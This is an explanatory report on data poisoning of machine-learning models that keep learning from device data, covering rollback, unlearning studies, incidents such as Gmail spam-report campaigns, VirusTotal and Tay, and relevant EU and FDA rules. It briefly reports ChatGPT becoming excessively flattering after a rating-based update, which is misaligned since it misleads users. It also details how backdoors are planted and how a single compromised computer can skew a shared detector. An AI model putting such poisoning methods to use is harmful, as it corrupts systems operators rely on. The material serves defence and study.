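The trusted examples also need protection, because an attacker who can add false examples to both the training and test data can make a poisoned model look accurate. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) therefore proposes cryptographic protection for the test set, the training data, the training software and the finished model.

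A model that passes can go to a small part of the fleet first, in a staged release. If the operator of 10,000 machines installs the new model on 100 of them and keeps the old one on the rest, a general failure of the new model would affect only 1% of the fleet, and the operator could compare those machines with the others.

Rare failures take longer to appear. If the new model causes a visible failure once in 1,000 machine-days, a one-day trial on 100 machines has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 30-day trial on the same machines has about a 95% chance. Even a long trial may not reveal a backdoor, since the attacker can wait until the model is on every machine before using the trigger.

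### Going back to an earlier model

If a poisoned model is deployed, the quickest remedy is rollback, which means putting an earlier version back into service. To do this, the operator needs saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, which can take up little space compared with the training data. A year of daily checkpoints for a 4 MB model takes about 1.5 GB.

The hard part is choosing a model version from before the poisoning, which may have begun months before anyone noticed. The operator can use the intake log to find when the suspect device first sent data and which training runs used that data. If the model has a replay buffer, the operator must also restore or clean the buffer, or the next training round could poison the restored model again with the same data.

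Rollback also discards everything the model has learned from honest devices since that version. If the fleet's pumps have been fitted with new bearings since then, the old model will give wrong results for them. To catch up, the operator can retrain from the old checkpoint on the later data, leaving out the suspect device's data. If the device joined on day 300 of a year, this means repeating 65 days of training instead of 365.

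Repeating the training requires the raw data, including readings that the filter rejected. In the one-number model, an attacker who pushed the estimate far enough caused the software to reject every honest reading. An operator who kept only the accepted readings would have only the attacker's data to train on. Deleting data after 90 days also limits how much training the operator can repeat.

Recovery is harder when the data stay on the devices. In federated learning with secure aggregation, the server has only the sum of each round's updates, so it can't remove one device's update and redo the round. The fan monitor keeps only one reading in memory at a time while it trains, so if it has no older copy of its model, its owner can only reset it and retrain it beside a machine that a technician has checked.

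### Tracing the harm to its source

Sometimes the operator notices a wrong prediction before suspecting any device. With daily checkpoints, they can search for the update that caused it. They test the checkpoint from the middle of the year, then repeat with the half that contains the change. Finding the day among 365 takes at most nine tests. The dataset version for that day lists the devices that contributed.

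This search finds the update after which the error appeared, but earlier updates may have set it up. In Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack, the search would have identified the clean final batch instead of the poisoned batches before it.

Influence functions, another approach, estimate how much a particular prediction would change if one training example had been given slightly more or less weight, without retraining the model for every example. An engineer could apply one to a missed fault and look for a device whose readings repeatedly rank among the most influential. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to remove the effects of poisoned data from a model.

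### Retraining when some of the poison is missing

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples removes their influence completely if the operator has found them all. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024) tested the case where the operator has found only some. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small white patch to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and giving those images the wrong label. Then they retrained the model without a random subset of the 500.

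Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the operator had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. The remaining images, up to 100 or so, were enough to teach the model the backdoor again. This fits the finding in language models that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

The result was different when the researchers swapped cat and dog labels without adding a trigger. Each additional mislabelled image they found and removed improved the retrained model.

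An alternative called selective synaptic dampening required the operator to identify much less of the poisoned data. It shrinks parameters that matter far more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the operator had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but accuracy on other images fell by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely on the swapped labels, probably because that manipulation affected many parameters a little instead of a few strongly. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

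Provenance could make ordinary retraining more useful for undoing a poisoned update. If the operator can use the log to trace all the poisoned images found so far to one camera, they can remove everything that camera sent before retraining, including poisoned images that nobody has recognised. This also removes some clean images, but the loss is small in a large dataset. The method works less well if the attacker has used many devices, though a shared software version or location might still connect them.

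### Whether unlearning removes the poison

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain examples, using much less computation than full retraining. Researchers developed it mainly for people who want their personal data removed, but it could also remove the effects of poisoned data.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation needed for the original training. The table shows an image classifier's accuracy after an attack that poisoned 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images to worsen its overall performance. Random guessing would score 10%.

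| What the operator does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Retrains without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continues training the whole model on the clean data | 86.7% |
| Trains the model to change its answers on the poison and keep them elsewhere (SCRUB) | 84.2% |
| Continues training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Resets the last layers and trains them again | 43.3% |
| Reverses the training steps for the poison | 10.0% |

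Some of the methods damaged the model more than the attack did. Continuing to train on clean data, which a model that receives honest readings every day could do, came close to full retraining. However, it usually failed against targeted poison, even though the model's overall accuracy stayed competitive. An operator who checked only accuracy could conclude that the model had recovered while the planted error was still there.

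The researchers also developed a more sensitive test. They added faint random noise to some of the training images and kept a copy of the noise. If a model has learned from such an image, its response to changes in the image's pixels correlates slightly with the noise. Perfect unlearning would remove this correlation, but none of the methods removed it completely. A standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still responds to deleted examples as it does to training data, had suggested that most of the methods worked.

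Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the parameters farther than the same number of ordinary ones, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. The poison also moves them in directions that clean data hardly affect. Suppose the poison changes one parameter from 0 to 5, and clean readings give a gradient of zero for that parameter. That parameter will stay at 5 no matter how long the model trains on clean readings.

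If the second explanation is right and unlearning has to use the poisoned examples to reverse their effect, an operator who deletes them on discovery makes recovery harder. It would be better to move them to a separate store that training can't read. Xue's tool supports something similar, because withdrawing an author only marks the records, which stay in place until the operator deletes them separately.

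In *MUBox* (2025), unlearning could remove some poison when the operator had already identified it, but its success varied a lot with the type of attack and the setting. The problem may not be specific to poison, since *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can remain distinguishable from a retrained one even when all the data are clean.

### Deletion requests as a way in

An attacker can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a weak backdoor and later asks the operator to delete clean data. Training on that data had given the model associations that conflicted with the trigger, so unlearning the data makes the trigger more effective, even though the request contained nothing poisoned.

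*Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can design training data that makes later unlearning slow and computationally intensive. The attacker contributes the data like any other user, then asks the operator to delete it. The extra computation harms the operator even if the model stays accurate.

An operator can't simply refuse deletion requests from device owners, because some owners have a legal right to erasure. The operator can delete the stored data promptly, but put the model through the same tests and staged release as any other update after unlearning that data. The operator can also limit how much unlearning a single account can trigger in a day and handle larger requests together at the next full retraining.

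## How often does this happen, and how do operators update their models in practice?

Attackers have tried to poison models that learn from live data, but the documented cases involve spam reports, malware samples and chat messages rather than sensor readings. The July 2026 version of ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, contained 68 cases. (ATLAS is separate from the *Atlas* design for signed training records.) Fifty are exercises by researchers and 18 are real incidents. Judging by their descriptions, only two of the 18 involve poisoned training data, and neither involves data from sensors.

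Seven of the incidents date from 2025 or 2026. They involve malicious code in shared models and software tools, malware that uses or tries to fool language models, and the mass copying of a language model's answers. None involves an operator training on device data. The database can list only incidents that someone noticed and made public, so such cases may exist.

ATLAS also rates how well established each technique is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident, and "demonstrated" as shown to work in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. ATLAS rates poisoning training data as realized, but rates manipulating the physical place where a model's data is collected, as in the fan experiment, as only demonstrated.

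### Attempts to poison a working system

The best-documented attempts targeted Gmail's spam filter. Gmail users can report messages in their spam folder as "not spam", and those reports can become training data. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account from Google, describes how advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter had learned between spam and legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

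Bursztein doesn't report that any of them succeeded. Gmail combined several classifiers with a sender-reputation system, so corrupting one part would not necessarily have let the spam through. Laboratory work suggests that a simpler filter might have been badly damaged. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

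The second case concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn a single sample into many variants, and had uploaded them within a short time. Most of the variants would not run, but several security companies began to classify them as that ransomware. ATLAS concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to train the companies' models to recognise the family.

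As in a fleet that shares one data store, a single contributor could affect several companies' models at once. The attacker was careless, since every variant had the same compile time, the timestamp that records when a program was built. ATLAS reports neither a motive nor how much worse the models became, so the case is better evidence that false data reached training than that it did serious harm.

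Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case and the hardest to classify. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016, designed to learn from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, it began to write similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. ATLAS calls the whole episode poisoning. However, CNN (2016) reported that users could also tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would then post whatever they had written, so some of the worst posts may have been simple repetition, which required no learning.

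### False readings that fooled a live service

Other incidents involved false inputs to a live service, with no sign that they changed its model. In early 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin. CNN reported that Google Maps showed traffic jams on streets that looked empty in his video. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The trick stopped working when Weckert stood still, and he often had to go up and down the same street before a jam appeared.

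When another vehicle using Maps drove past, the map showed the street as normal again. Data from that one device outweighed misleading data from 99 others. Google didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that slow phones could belong to pedestrians, whereas a car moving at normal speed can't be stuck in a jam. If so, what the readings implied about traffic mattered more than how many devices sent them.

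The phones worked properly and reported their true positions, so checking signatures and attestation would have revealed nothing wrong. In that respect, the stunt resembles the factory's release of gas beside accurate sensors. None of the accounts shows that the false jams corrupted a model. They could have if Google had later trained a traffic forecast on that day's records, though a few hours of data from a few streets would probably have had little effect.

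In one ATLAS incident, which began in 2018, two people in China used customised phones to deceive the face recognition system of a Shanghai tax office. They then sent invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. This was evasion, because the attackers needed the system to accept a false face at login and had no reason to change what it would learn.

### One compromised computer among 247

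*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020), published by the security company WithSecure, reports tests of poisoning on data from 247 working computers. The attacks were simulated, but the setup is close to a fleet of devices that report to an operator every day.

The model looks for unusual pairs of programs in which one starts the other. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt. When it does, a malicious document may be responsible. Each computer counts how often each program starts each other program over 24 hours and sends its table of counts to a server. The server adds the tables together and sends the combined model back to all the computers.

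The model compares how often a pair of programs occurs with how common each program is separately. Suppose that, out of a million launches, Word starts 10,000 and the command prompt is the program started in 10,000. If the two were unrelated, Word would start the command prompt about 100 times, so a count of 1 is suspicious. If an attacker reports 200 extra launches of this pair, the count rises to 201 while the expected number rises only to about 104, and the pair looks ordinary.

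The real model then sorts the scores into categories from 1 (the most normal 90% of launches) to 90 (the most suspicious). The attacker controls one computer, can read the combined model there, and wants a chosen pair to receive a lower category on every computer after the next update. They don't know what the other 246 computers will report. The table shows the three methods the researchers tried.

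| Method | What the attacker reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the chosen pair look common | Extra launches of that pair | Worked in about half the cases with the calculated number, and in all cases with 20% more |
| Make its two programs look rare | Negative counts for each program | Worked in 70% to 80% of cases |
| Make other pairs look stranger | 9,047 launches of unrelated rare pairs | One pair fell from category 50 to 30 |
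| Make other pairs look stranger | 345,466 launches of unrelated rare pairs | Another pair fell from category 40 to 10 |

The first method was the most practical. If one of the two programs was not very common, a few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough. An average computer reported about 91,000 launches a day, so the false ones hardly stood out. The second method would fail the simplest format check, because a real launch count cannot be negative.

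Kravchik and colleagues' attacks on water-plant detectors required repeated retraining, but here the attacker needed only one update. The server accepted any count, and the counts had no physical limit, unlike the readings from a tank's level gauge, which can't go above full.

Honest computers also differed greatly from one another, which made the attacks harder to detect. One reported 5.6 million launches, a quarter of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this variation ruled out rejecting tables that looked unlike the others or unlike the combined model. Comparing a computer's table with its own earlier ones worked better. Adding 13,683 or more false launches to a table that normally held about 93,000 made a visible change, but a few hundred were still difficult to detect. The researchers also suggest monitoring the category thresholds during retraining. That would have revealed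 the attack with 345,466 launches, but the one with 9,047 could have passed for concept drift.

They also suggest giving every computer equal weight by converting its counts into shares that add up to 1. They hadn't tested this, but by a rough calculation, each of the 247 computers would supply 0.4% of the model. They estimate that moving a pair to category 10 with the third method takes false launches equal to about 1% of the data, and moving it to category 1 takes about 10%. With equal weighting, an attacker would therefore need at least 3 computers to reach category 10 and 25 to reach category 1. One computer might still be enough for the small attack, whose 9,047 launches made up only 0.04% of the data.

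### How operators release new versions

These attacks depend on an operator who accepts new data automatically and sends the result to every device. Bursztein recommends a more careful process for systems that fight spam and abuse:

- Limit how much of the training data a small group of users or network addresses can supply, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same user.
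- Compare the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic before relying on it. In a "dark launch", the new version makes predictions, but the service doesn't act on them.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of normal examples and known attacks, and release a new version only if it classifies them accurately.

He presents these as advice to others and doesn't say exactly how Gmail applies them. They amount to learning in reviewed batches. Since spam changes quickly, the advice suggests that a service can adapt to fast-changing attacks without updating its model after every example.

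The device systems described earlier are too few to establish what is usual, especially for robots and medical devices. The dairy model and Boadu and colleagues' system don't yet retrain automatically, and the fan monitor that adjusts itself on the spot is a research prototype. BMW collects its videos centrally, which at least gives its engineers a chance to check the data before training. According to the NIST taxonomy, retraining on data from the running plant is common mainly for detectors that protect industrial control systems.

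Consumer AI products sometimes learn from their users' reactions too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This was an accident rather than an attack, but the company's pre-release tests did not prevent it. Deliberate manipulation of ratings is common elsewhere. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan leaving thousands of one-star reviews in 2017 to push CNN's app down the rankings, and advises designers to assume that attackers will abuse any feedback mechanism.

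### Why the record is so thin

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there had been almost no prominent news stories about major poisoning incidents, and cited Tay as an exception. One explanation is that such attacks are rare. An attacker needs access to a device or its surroundings, some knowledge of the model, and often months of work, and a reviewed update can undo the attack. Estimates of how many devices an attacker could realistically compromise in a very large fleet are also low. And an attacker who can falsify a reading may get what they want immediately, as the two people at the tax office did, without waiting for a model to learn from it.

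The other explanation is that victims rarely notice poisoning, or don't disclose it. A factory that lost a machine because of a poisoned detector like the one in the fan experiment would probably blame a poor model or bad luck. To find the cause, its engineers would need the old training data, which the operator may have deleted. McAfee's researchers noticed the VirusTotal uploads because they came in a sudden wave, so a slower and more varied campaign could have gone unnoticed. The Gmail attempts became public because someone at Google chose to write about them. A plant operator may see little reason to do the same, particularly if the weakness still exists.

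The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of system. Anyone can create email accounts and report messages, the profit from spam is obvious, and Google could see the attacks in its own records. Attempts on such open services seem to be routine. A closed fleet of pumps is harder to reach, but attacks on it are also harder for its operator to recognise, so the absence of reports is much weaker evidence of how often they happen. Counting incidents can't establish how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many systems learn from device data or how many of their operators look for poisoning.

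An operator could test whether it would detect an attack by having its own staff feed harmless false readings into a few devices and recording whether anybody noticed before the next model was released. If most of these tests went undetected, the lack of reported attacks would be much weaker evidence that attacks are rare.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

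The article doesn't ban live learning or specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand or which tests an update must pass. It also covers only some of the systems discussed here. Software that acts as a safety component in a water supply can count as high-risk, and so can many medical devices, but a monitor that signals when a dairy should replace a valve probably doesn't. The article mostly doesn't apply to cars, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle rules.

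The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Operators therefore need to check the current text for the dates that apply to a particular product.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would make frequent retraining impractical, so the law allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer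 can make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

A plan for a wearable heart monitor might let the manufacturer retrain the model every three months, provided that each new version performs at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of recordings. Like other tests on trusted examples, this one could miss a backdoor. The plan can include both automatic and manual updates, but it would not cover a monitor that kept adjusting itself to its wearer in ways nobody had specified beforehand.
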